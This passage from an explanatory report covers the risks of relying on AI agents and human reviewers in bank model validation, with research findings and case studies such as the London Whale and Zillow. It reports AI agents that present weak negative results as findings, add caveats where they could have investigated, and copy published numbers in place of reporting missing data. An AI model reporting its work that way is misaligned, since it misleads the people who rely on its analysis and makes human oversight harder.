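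The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, completed all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The reviewers found that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence. The agents had proposed hypotheses much like those of the human authors, but rejected them after tests on small or artificial datasets and presented these weak negative results as real findings.

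A bank could get a false all-clear in the same way. Suppose an agent checks a sample of 40 borrowers from a group with a 6% default rate, three times the usual rate. The sample will contain at most one default about 30% of the time, and the agent might then report that the group is safe.

The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance over dozens of rounds and raised many of the objections that the human experts made later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A caveat in an AI-written report may therefore refer to a serious problem that the agent could have investigated but didn't. If the invented note ended with a line about changes in payment reference numbers, the bank should investigate that line first.

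Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. But two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had done the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. A larger test is planned with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, which may do better.

### Where AI results hold up

Agents do much better on tasks that can be scored automatically. Kirgis and colleagues cite several such tasks in which agents beat human experts, including speeding up the training of small language models. A wrong answer does little harm in these tasks because automatic scoring catches it and the agent tries again.

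AI agents are also good at reproducing published results. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues gave agents the original data and code from 54 social science papers and asked for 221 specific results. Claude Code, running on Opus 4.6, got 93.4% right. Codex, running on GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1%, partly because it failed to run some of the code. In 2024, the best agent scored 19% on the hardest part of a comparable test. The newer test is easier in one respect, because apart from ten deliberately impossible tasks, it included only results that people had already reproduced three times.

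Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave agents the harder task of writing the analysis code for 48 papers themselves. The three best agents' estimates had the same sign as the original over 85% of the time and fell within the original's 95% confidence interval over 70% of the time.

Many of the remaining errors may come from poor records. In the immigration study, Alizadeh and colleagues also asked two agents to reproduce 72 published figures. With the original code, both agents reproduced them all. Without it, they rarely matched them exactly, partly because the paper did not mention several decisions about the data. For example, one income variable used 999,996 to mean "no answer", and an analyst who missed this would treat the code as a real income. A bank's payment records may contain similar codes that only the staff who work with them know about.

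Quick reproduction also makes it easier to check how much a result depends on the analyst's choices. In the statistics blog post *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, Jessica (2026) notes that anyone can now ask Claude Code to recreate a paper's analysis and add variations. The bank could recalculate the agent's default rates under several definitions in an afternoon. That would expose a coding mistake or a fragile result, but not a fault in the payment records.

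An agent that does this checking should not see the published result first. In the test by Alizadeh and colleagues, the correct response to the ten impossible tasks was to report that data or code was missing. Both agents did so every time when they had only the research files. When they also had the published paper, accuracy fell to 63.3% for Claude Code and 90.0% for Codex, because the agents sometimes copied the published number. When they were also told to find results that matched the paper, accuracy was 70.0% for Claude Code and 60.0% for Codex.

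Each figure comes from only ten tasks, run three times, so the smaller differences are weak evidence. But for Claude Code, seeing the expected answer seems to have done as much damage without the added instruction as with it. If the bank asks a second agent to check the note against the repayment ledger, it should give that agent the ledger and the question but not the first agent's default rates.

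### Backtests and what the model remembers

A bank might also test an AI system's judgment on past events, but the system's training data may include the outcomes. A language model learns from text up to a cutoff date, and much of that text describes what happened to companies, markets and the economy.

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with a training cutoff of October 2023, could recall the exact level of the S&P 500 share index on some dates. They then told it to ignore everything after 2010 and forecast whether quarterly economic growth would exceed 2.5%, as it did in about half of quarters. The model was right for 98.0% of quarters after 2010, slightly more than for earlier quarters, but for only 40% of quarters after its real cutoff. The 40% is imprecise because it covers few quarters, but it is far below 98%.

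A worthless trading strategy can look excellent if the model remembers even a few past results. Suppose a share rises or falls by 1% each day with equal probability. A model with no skill remembers the result for one day in ten and guesses the rest, so it is right 55% of the time. It earns an average of 0.1% a day before costs, for an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.6. After its training cutoff, its expected profit is zero. Correcting for the number of trials would not help, as with the planted strategy that used the next day's price.

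Hiding names and dates does not reliably prevent a model from using hindsight. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o a transcript of a company's call with investors after removing names, numbers, places and dates. The model still identified the furniture company Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018. It also recognised Apple, Meta and Microsoft every time from other masked transcripts. Even when a model does not recognise the company, it could still draw on information from its training about how the whole industry fared.

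Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that a model's forecasts about the period before its training cutoff cannot separate skill from memory. An accurate forecast could come from either, and an inaccurate one may come from a model that has memorized the outcome but is imitating someone who does not know it.

Hindsight is a bigger problem for tasks that require judgment than for tasks where it would not change the answer, such as copying an invoice number. For example, a model trained on text about the 2008 crisis may rate the tone of an optimistic 2007 article about housing as negative.

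*Profit Mirage* (2025) introduces a benchmark for measuring this kind of leakage in AI trading agents and a framework that uses counterfactuals to reduce it. A counterfactual test generally changes facts in the input, for example by turning a reported profit into a loss. An agent that relies on the input should then change its trade, while one that relies on a memorized share price may not. The framework's developers report that it outperforms existing methods on data outside the original sample, but they were evaluating their own system.

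*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) presents a statistical test for whether a forecast appears accurate because the model memorised the outcome. The simplest safeguard is to ask about events that have not happened yet. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) does this by testing models' estimates of economic indicators in real time.

The invented bank's borrowers are probably too obscure for a model to have memorized individually. But its training data may well show that restaurants suffered in 2020, which would inflate its score on a backtest that had it rate borrowers as of the start of that year. Defaults after the model's training cutoff make a safer test. The bank would have to ask the vendor for the cutoff date, and ask again after each update, because a newer model may have been trained on events that came after the old one's cutoff.

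### Explanations written after the fact

A good explanation normally counts in a model's favour when validators assess its conceptual soundness. In *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, Novy-Marx and Velikov (2025) showed how easily AI can mass-produce such explanations. They searched more than 30,000 possible predictors of share returns, drawn from company accounts, and kept 96 that passed a demanding set of statistical tests. Language models then wrote three complete papers about each predictor, each with its own theoretical justification. Some of the papers cited works that do not exist.

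A later summary by Novy-Marx and Velikov describes four papers that the model wrote for each of 95 predictors. One paper attributes the pattern to investors absorbing information slowly, another to companies' production and a third to people's consumption. For the fourth, the model could choose its own explanation. More than one of these explanations could be partly true, but the model would have written all four whether or not they were true. Novy-Marx and Velikov warn that AI could "industrialize HARKing" (hypothesising after the results are known).

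The experiment casts doubt only on the explanations as evidence. The predictors may well be real, since they passed the statistical tests before any AI wrote about them. An explanation supports a pattern only if explanations are easier to produce for real patterns than for false ones. Suppose an expert who has not seen the results can give a good reason for 60% of real patterns and 20% of false ones. A good reason from that expert triples the odds that a pattern is real, raising the earlier 14% chance to about 33%. If a language model that has seen the results writes a convincing reason for 95% of both real and false patterns, the chance stays at 14%.

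A validator can quickly test a model's explanation of a result by giving the same model the opposite result in a fresh session and asking it to explain that one. If the second explanation is just as convincing, the first should carry almost no weight.

An explanation is more useful when it predicts something else the bank can check. If businesses short of cash change processors to get their money sooner, most switchers should have moved to processors that pay out faster, and their cash balances should have been falling beforehand. Borrowers who moved to a slower processor for lower fees should default no more often than anyone else. Loan officers could check the contracts and account records of all 300 switchers. If the borrowers with slower payments default just as often as the other switchers, the agent's explanation is probably wrong, and the bank should recheck whether the agent counted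 unmatched payments as missed.

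## Experiments on whether reviewers catch errors

The rules on AI in banking all rely on people to catch an AI system's errors. At the invented bank, that job falls to the loan manager, who reads the agent's note and decides whether to sell $400 million of loans. Experiments on doctors, recruiters and lenders suggest that people often accept bad advice from an AI system, though how often depends on what they know and how easily they can check it.

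### Doctors with wrong diagnoses in front of them

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases from scans and short descriptions. One group worked alone, while the others saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4 in one of three formats.

| Format of the advice | Cases in which the AI was wrong | Radiologists who gave the same wrong diagnosis | Accuracy compared with working alone |
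|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 25% | 25% to 31% | 5.0 points higher (could be chance) |
| Five possible diagnoses, ranked and briefly justified | 35% | 63% to 80% | 2.5 points higher (could be chance) |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 20% | 30% | 12.2 points higher |

The ranges in the third column depend on whether the AI's explanation was also wrong. Some radiologists would have made the same mistakes without the AI, so these figures overstate its influence.

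The ranked list did badly, which is surprising because doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one answer too soon. But GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven cases per format, and these were not all the same cases across formats. GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant.

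A smaller trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, involved 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the planted errors lowered scores on the other three by an average of about 28 points.

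Using the AI was optional, but according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the doctors used it. Both groups had access to it, so the trial cannot show whether the doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice did lower accuracy below the unaided level, though correct advice helped a great deal.

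### Hiring and lending

The experiment closest to the bank's situation is reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, from the European Commission's research centre. They recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Germany and Italy in 2023. The bankers chose one loan applicant from each pair and earned whatever their borrower repaid in a game with real money. About a third of the participants decided alone, a third worked with a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third worked with a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men.

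The participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, even though the researchers had told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. This is good evidence that human review does not necessarily remove an AI system's bias. It is weaker evidence that reviewers overlook mistakes, because the generic AI predicted repayment more accurately (91.7% against 84.5%, on the data used to build both), so a banker who wanted to earn more had a reason to follow it. In later interviews, participants said that they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

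*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test with 528 people, who had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three candidates to interview. Without AI, or with recommendations that favoured no racial group, they chose White and non-White candidates equally often. When the simulated AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. The candidates had similar qualifications, so participants may have treated the AI as a tie-breaker, and might have resisted a recommendation of a clearly worse candidate. But a bank manager whose only information about defaults is the agent's table also has little basis for overruling the agent.

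In accounting, a survey reported in Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* found that 26% of respondents had seen AI errors reach their board or people outside the company. A survey cannot measure how many other errors reviewers caught first.

### How much expertise helps

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of mammograms correctly. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell at every level of experience, to 19.8% for inexperienced readers, 24.8% for the moderately experienced and 45.5% for the very experienced.

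Later studies are more encouraging. The mammogram study used a fake AI, whereas Spitzer and colleagues used real mistakes made by GPT-4 and found that most radiologists rejected them in two of the three formats. They also included a group without AI, and the comparison showed that the advice could help on balance despite its errors.

Expertise in the task itself seems to protect people from AI errors more than general experience does. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants made their own identification before seeing an AI's. Members of the public switched from a different first answer to the AI's wrong one at a rate of 9.0%, compared with 3.9% for cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Prior experience of hiring or of AI made no difference in the CV experiment, and 20 hours of AI training did not stop the doctors in Pakistan from following planted errors.

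Specialists also have less to gain from AI advice. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that AI-generated lists of possible diagnoses improved the accuracy of less experienced doctors but not of specialists. So the people who most need AI advice are often the least able to recognize its errors.

Some automation bias in experiments may come from participants who have no reason to be careful. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine used online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias, and the few that found only weak signs of it, had experts do something close to their real work. The two trials with radiologists and doctors suggest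 this is only part of the explanation, although their participants knew that no patient would suffer from a mistake.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Reviewers can anchor on a conclusion they read before the evidence. Someone who reads "these borrowers default far more often" and then opens the loan files will tend to notice the late payments and overlook the punctual ones. An open question such as "How often do these borrowers default?" does not suggest an answer.

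Explanations can make this worse. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which reviews earlier experiments, reports that explanations can increase people's reliance on an AI, and that they reduce it only when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task from scratch. This may be why step-by-step reasoning helped the radiologists, who could compare each step with the scan. The loan manager has no such source, so the agent's story about businesses short of cash would make its note more persuasive without making it easier to check.

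The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work and when they had a more favourable view of AI. At the bank, approving the note takes one click, while disputing it might take an afternoon of checking the ledger and an awkward conversation with whoever wants to sell.

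Rare errors are probably harder to catch than common ones. In the medical experiments, between 20% and 50% of the AI's answers were wrong, so an alert participant would soon have learned to be suspicious. Users of an agent that matches invoices correctly for months learn to trust it. If only one output in 200 is wrong, a reviewer who checks carefully will find nothing on most days and may stop looking. The experiments therefore probably overestimate how often reviewers catch errors in a usually reliable system, but we can't tell by how much from their design.

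Adding reviewers does not help if each one relies on the others. Suppose a careful reviewer catches half of all false claims. Three such reviewers working independently would miss one false claim in eight. But if each catches only 20% because they assume the others have checked properly, together they miss 0.8³, or 51%, slightly more than one careful reviewer would miss alone. *Trust or Verify?*, the protocol for the trial in Pakistan, lists this diffusion of responsibility among the likely causes of automation bias, along with long shifts. Both are plausible, but the trial tested neither, since it varied only whether the advice contained errors.

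### Remedies that researchers have tried

In the experiments reviewed in *Trusting the Tool*, people over-relied on AI less when they committed to an answer before seeing the AI's. This method may not work equally well in every profession, and *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that compulsory checks can become a formality or make people hold more firmly to a mistaken first view. The method is also harder to apply to an out-of-scope finding, because nobody at the bank had thought about payment processors until the agent mentioned them. The bank can still give a human reviewer the question without the answer, as it would with a second agent.

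*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts that interrupt people as they review an AI's plan for a piece of writing. People were best at judging whether the work contained errors when the prompts asked about the plan's assumptions. Those who had to consider "what if" scenarios did slightly worse than those with no prompts, and most differences in over-reliance between the groups were not statistically significant. Making people think harder is apparently not enough unless it directs them to the weak point. In the agent's note, the weak point would be the assumption that the borrower had missed a payment because the agent failed to match it.

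Warnings from other AI systems have shown some promise. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 72 doctors were given six cases with advice from ChatGPT, and the advice contained errors in three of them. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three AI models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). They saw both signals together, so the trial cannot show which one helped.

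Another approach is to show the evidence but withhold the recommendation. The closest test is *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), in which clinicians saw only some of an AI's predictions. Withholding the others reduced the harm from wrong advice, but the clinicians missed more conditions that patients had. A bank that suppressed its agent's doubtful notes would face the same trade-off, since some of the loans those notes covered would be bad.

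Making claims easy to look up may bring the largest practical benefit. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant on debt lawsuits in which the debtor had not responded. In these cases, a reviewer has to confirm that the creditor's papers meet each legal requirement. Reviewers with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate, which implies a rise from about 88% to 94%, and they spent over 25% less time on each requirement. They made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed and 48% fewer about the debtor's address. A reviewer can look up both of these facts in a document, unlike a forecast of which borrowers will default next year.

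Seeded errors are mistakes that a firm plants among real outputs. Both trials with doctors used them to measure how many mistakes people catch, not to keep people alert, and a bank could do the same. Suppose it plants 20 false claims among a year's outputs and its reviewers catch 12, or 60%. If they also catch 6 real errors, there were probably about 10 in total, and 4 got through. With 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could be from 36% to 81%, and the estimate also assumes that real errors are no harder to spot than planted ones. Even so, the bank would learn more from this than from a log of approvals. It must remove the planted claims before anybody acts on them.

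### When AI produces more than people can review

Reviewers who can catch errors still need time to do so. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output within a year by using AI. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 proposed code changes from January 2024 to April 2026. Colleagues normally review each change before the company merges it into its product.

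By April 2026, the average active developer was proposing 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The total number of changes had grown 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load had doubled.

| Share of changes that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
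| Any automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer wrote comments on about three changes a month throughout the period, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The amount of careful review therefore seems to have grown only as fast as the number of reviewers. Together, the table and the growth in volume imply that the number of changes that went through without any written human comment roughly quadrupled.

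Despite this, the usual signs of trouble did not appear. The company merged nearly the same share of changes as before. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share than before. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

An optimistic reading is that the lost human review had added little. Many software changes are routine, and automated reviewers may now catch the mistakes people used to catch. Approval without comment can also mean that a competent colleague read the change and found nothing wrong.

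A pessimist could argue that these measures would look much the same even if quality had fallen. Merge rates stay high if reviewers become lenient. A revert requires somebody to notice a problem, and some faults take months to surface. He and colleagues point out that neither measure captures security incidents or code that has become harder to maintain, and that developers may have used AI for the safer changes. They conclude only that quality did not suddenly collapse, which seems right.

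Neither reading is very reassuring for the bank. The software company can usually undo a bad change, so it can let some through and watch what happens. But the bank would face the same limit on careful review. If checking one note against the ledger takes six hours, a full-time reviewer can check about six a week. If agents produced 30 notes a week, the bank would need five reviewers to check them all, and with only one it would have to choose which notes to check properly.

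### A second AI as the reviewer

Automated review is the obvious way around this limit, and it works to the extent that the second system makes different mistakes from the first. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models' mistakes differ, using multiple-choice answers from hundreds of models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%.

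Models from the same company made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A bank that pays for the two best models to get a second opinion may therefore find that opinion less independent than it expects.

Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. A grader marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake, so each one overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

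A small example shows what shared errors cost. Suppose an AI analyst makes 100 false claims, and a second AI reviews them. If its mistakes are independent of the analyst's and it misses 10% of false claims, 10 survive. Now suppose it shares the misunderstanding behind 50 of the claims and still misses 10% of the rest. Then 55 survive. A clerk who misses 30% of false claims, but for unrelated reasons, would leave only 30. The clerk makes more mistakes than the independent AI reviewer but is far more useful than the one that shares the analyst's errors. (The 50 is an invented figure. The measured 60% applies only when both models are wrong, and a second model often gets the answer right.)

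Adding more models does not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, though with 15 models some would be right by luck. This suggests that a bank should look further when one model disagrees with the rest, rather than simply accept the majority answer.

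AI reviewers can still make valid criticisms that human reviewers miss. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists assess reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two humans and 5.1% for a human and an AI. When an AI raised a point that no human had, the point was correct 81.8% of the time. Adding one AI to a human panel therefore brings in almost as different a view as adding another person would, but three AIs on a panel are more likely to repeat each other's criticisms.

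*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) surveyed researchers who had received AI reviews at a large conference. Of those surveyed, 53.9% found the reviews useful, but 49.4% thought the reviews had overlooked points that a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said that the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper.

AI analysts can agree after AI review without having found the right answer. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), AI agents analysed the same data separately and then reviewed each other's papers. Their results still differed afterwards, and where they did converge, the agents seemed to be imitating papers they had been shown as examples rather than responding to criticism.

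AI review is more dependable for narrow tasks with clear criteria. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, an AI judge's ratings closely matched doctors' ratings on one task involving questions from surgical patients. The bank could reasonably use a second AI to check that every default in the agent's table has a loan number and a date, but it would still need the ledger to find out whether those borrowers defaulted.

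### Arranging a review that works

The evidence most clearly supports having the invented note checked by someone who knows the repayment ledger and can look up each of the 300 borrowers in it. That person needs the records more than a course on AI. A list of the supposed defaults, with loan numbers and dates, would make the claim as easy to check as the balance in a debt lawsuit.

The reviewer should get the question first and write down the default rates from the ledger before reading the agent's figures or its explanation about cash flow. The evidence for this is weaker, but it takes almost no extra effort. One named person should be responsible for the answer and have several hours to work on it. That person or a senior colleague needs enough authority to stop the sale, which is part of what regulators mean by "effective challenge". A second AI can look for gaps in the reviewer's work.

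Over time, the bank should also measure how many planted errors its reviewers catch. A team that catches 19 of 20 has earned some trust, but if it catches 8, the bank should not treat its sign-off on the next note as evidence that the claim is true.

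## Cases in which organisations acted first

Nobody lost money or medical care when reviewers in those experiments missed an error. Outside the laboratory, investigators and reporters have described cases in which an organisation relied on a computer system's output and the errors harmed the organisation or other people. The four cases here date from 2012 to 2025 and involve a bank's risk model, a property company's price forecasts, a state's fraud rules and a federal department's AI tool. Only the last used a language model, but in each, somebody had to decide how far to trust a result before anyone had checked it thoroughly.

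### JPMorgan's new risk model

In early 2012, the chief investment office of JPMorgan, the largest US bank, held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value changes with how likely companies are to default. The office measured its risk partly by value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much its positions could lose on a bad day. If a 95% VaR is $67 million, the office should lose more than that on about one trading day in 20. JPMorgan set limits on VaR, and traders who reached a limit had to reduce their positions or get senior managers to raise the limit.

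In January the office went over its limit. *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C* (Metrick, 2019) reports that the office responded on 30 January by switching to a new VaR model, and its measured risk immediately appeared to fall by half. The traders kept buying, and a US Senate subcommittee investigation found that the portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of the year.

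Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* quotes a report by the bank's own task force, which says the new model relied on a series of Excel spreadsheets that someone had to fill in by copying and pasting. The bank never automated the calculations. Its model reviewers had approved the model, but under pressure. A week before the switch, the developer's supervisor, a trader whose own trading the risk model was supposed to restrain, emailed him to keep up the pressure for approval.

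One of the errors was in a formula that measured how much a rate had moved. The developer meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum, according to the task force as quoted in the New Statesman. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, dividing the change of 10 by the average, 105, gives 9.5%, while dividing it by the sum, 210, gives 4.8%. The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the formula halved every movement it measured and made the market look calmer than it was. The task force could not say how much of the fall in VaR this explained, because the error may not have affected every instrument.

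A validator who compared the two methods only on data from the first quarter of 2011 could easily have missed the problem. According to GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* (2012), the office's VaR for that quarter was $60 million under both the old and new methods. For the first quarter of 2012, it was $129 million under the old method and $67 million under the new one.

A better check would have been to run both models on the office's positions from that January and trace the difference in their risk estimates to particular instruments. The halved risk estimate was a finding like any other, and a very convenient one for the people who reported it. The bank could have kept the old limit until someone explained the difference.

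Metrick writes that the bank's chief investment officer learned on 23 March that the portfolio had breached another limit, on its losses if credit spreads (the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay) widened by 10%. She ordered the traders to stop immediately. On 10 May the bank disclosed a loss of about $2 billion and stated in its quarterly report that its disclosure controls were effective. The loss later reached nearly $6 billion, according to an order by the SEC, the US securities regulator, or at least $6.2 billion, according to the Senate subcommittee. The bank's model reviewers found the spreadsheet errors only after the trades had gone wrong.

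The spreadsheet was only partly to blame for the loss. The model did not choose the trades, and Metrick notes that the traders and their managers disregarded several other risk measures and limits during the same quarter. They might have ignored an accurate VaR too. But under the new model they did not have to request another increase in the limit, and that request would have brought the size of the portfolio to senior managers' attention two months earlier.

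### Zillow's home purchases

Zillow, a US property website known for its automated estimates of home values, also ran Zillow Offers, which bought homes directly from owners, made small repairs and resold them. To make an offer, the company had to forecast what a home would sell for several months later.

Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). It reduced the stated value of its unsold homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for many of them than it now expected to get back (Zillow Group, 2021). It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to buy (Zillow Group, 2021). When it announced the closure, Zillow owned about 9,800 homes and had contracts to buy roughly 8,200 more (RISMedia, 2021), which it still had to honour after discovering the error.

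The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) recounts that Zillow first blamed its trouble on a labour shortage, but that it soon became clear the company had overpaid for homes. In early November, Bloomberg reported that Zillow was offering about 7,000 homes to institutional investors for roughly $2.8 billion. The next day, Zillow announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut a quarter of its workforce. Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program* reports that the business lost $421 million before tax for the quarter.

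Zillow's forecasts were wrong, and it bought homes much faster than it could sell them. The $304 million write-down, spread over 9,680 purchases, comes to about $31,400 per home. The homes offered to investors had an average price of $400,000, so Zillow had overpaid by about 8%. If it had bought only as many homes as it sold, the same error on 3,032 homes would have cost about $95 million. By this measure, roughly two-thirds of the write-down came from buying faster than Zillow could sell. The estimate is crude because it spreads the loss evenly and ignores homes that Zillow bought and resold within the quarter.

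Buying faster can also make the error on each home larger. Owners know things about their homes that a forecast doesn't include, so they are more likely to accept an offer that is too high. Suppose Zillow makes 1,000 offers, half of them 5% too high and half 5% too low, so that the forecasts are right on average. If 60% of owners accept the high offers and 20% accept the low ones, Zillow buys 300 overpriced homes and 100 bargains, and overpays by 2.5% on average. A validator who compared the forecasts with sale prices across the whole market would find no bias.

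Zillow may have widened the gap deliberately. The Wall Street Journal reported after the closure that the company, trying to catch up with a rival, had sped up its purchases by offering well above what its algorithm and analysts estimated homes were worth. If so, part of the apparent forecast error was the result of a business decision, and a better forecast would not have prevented it.

The company's chief executive, Rich Barton, emphasised the market in explaining the closure, saying that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". Builder quotes Ali Wolf, an economist at the housing research firm Zonda, making a similar point: "COVID broke our models." Both statements are plausible, though a company would also be more comfortable blaming an unpredictable market than its own aggressive buying plan. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge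 capital need felled home buying business* quotes another reason for the closure, that running the business at a profitable scale would have taken too much of the company's capital.

The missing control was a limit on unsold homes. Each purchase was small for a company of Zillow's size, so Zillow could have stopped when results were poor, as could the bank making emergency loans after a flood. But this works only if results arrive before most of the money is spent. Zillow was buying about 105 homes a day. If three months passed between a typical purchase and its resale, the company would have bought nearly 9,700 homes before it learned how the first day's purchases had turned out. A rule that tied new purchases to recent sales would have slowed the buying automatically, regardless of the forecasts.

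### Michigan's fraud findings

The loss in Michigan fell on people who had no say in the decision. In October 2013, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a system called MiDAS to look for fraud in unemployment benefit claims. The system compared each claim with wage reports from employers. When the two seemed to conflict, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, and if it received no satisfactory answer, it issued a finding of fraud, in many cases without an employee looking at the file. The agency could then require the claimant to repay the benefits, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and take the money from wages and tax refunds.

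Some of the conflicts arose because employers reported wages by the quarter and the system sometimes spread the total evenly over all 13 weeks. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses her job and correctly claims benefits for the other eight. The system would record $500 in every week, so she would appear to have hidden eight weeks of earnings. Anyone who asked her employer when she last worked would have seen the mistake. Many claimants also missed the questionnaire because the agency had posted it to an online account they no longer used.

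Claimants appealed, and in 2015 their lawyers sued. The agency stopped issuing fully automatic findings that year, and later went back through the old ones. Its review, which it completed in 2017, gave these results:

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Wrong | Implied number of wrong findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | About 34,000 |
| With some involvement by staff | 22,589 | 44% | About 10,000 |

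A person wrongly found to have committed fraud may still have owed money, because an honest mistake can also lead to an overpayment, but honest mistakes do not carry a fraud penalty. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

The second row is probably more useful to other organisations. Findings that involved an employee were wrong about half as often as those the computer made alone, though some of that difference may reflect which cases reached an employee, since nobody assigned them at random. Even so, 44% is a very high error rate for a process with people in it. An employee who looks at the same averaged wages and the same unanswered questionnaire has little reason to disagree with the computer.

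MiDAS applied fixed rules, so a bank using similar software today could argue that the 2026 US guidance does not count it as a model. MiDAS still produced tens of thousands of false accusations, even though it was simple enough for an outsider to understand in an afternoon.

### Contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs

In early 2025, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care and benefits to veterans, was looking for contracts to cancel. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had sent it Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in health care or government. According to the news organisation ProPublica, on his second day he finished the first version of an AI tool for sorting the contracts, using AI to help write the code. The tool passed the text of each contract to a language model,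 which labelled the contract "munchable" if it seemed safe to cancel.

Lavingia used outdated, inexpensive models for the tool and gave them only about the first 2,500 words of each contract, although a long contract may not describe the work until later. His instructions, which ProPublica published and analysed, were to mark for cancellation anything that was not "directly supporting patient care". Neither he nor the model was equipped to determine what met that description. The model marked internet service for cancellation, although hospitals rely on it to treat patients.

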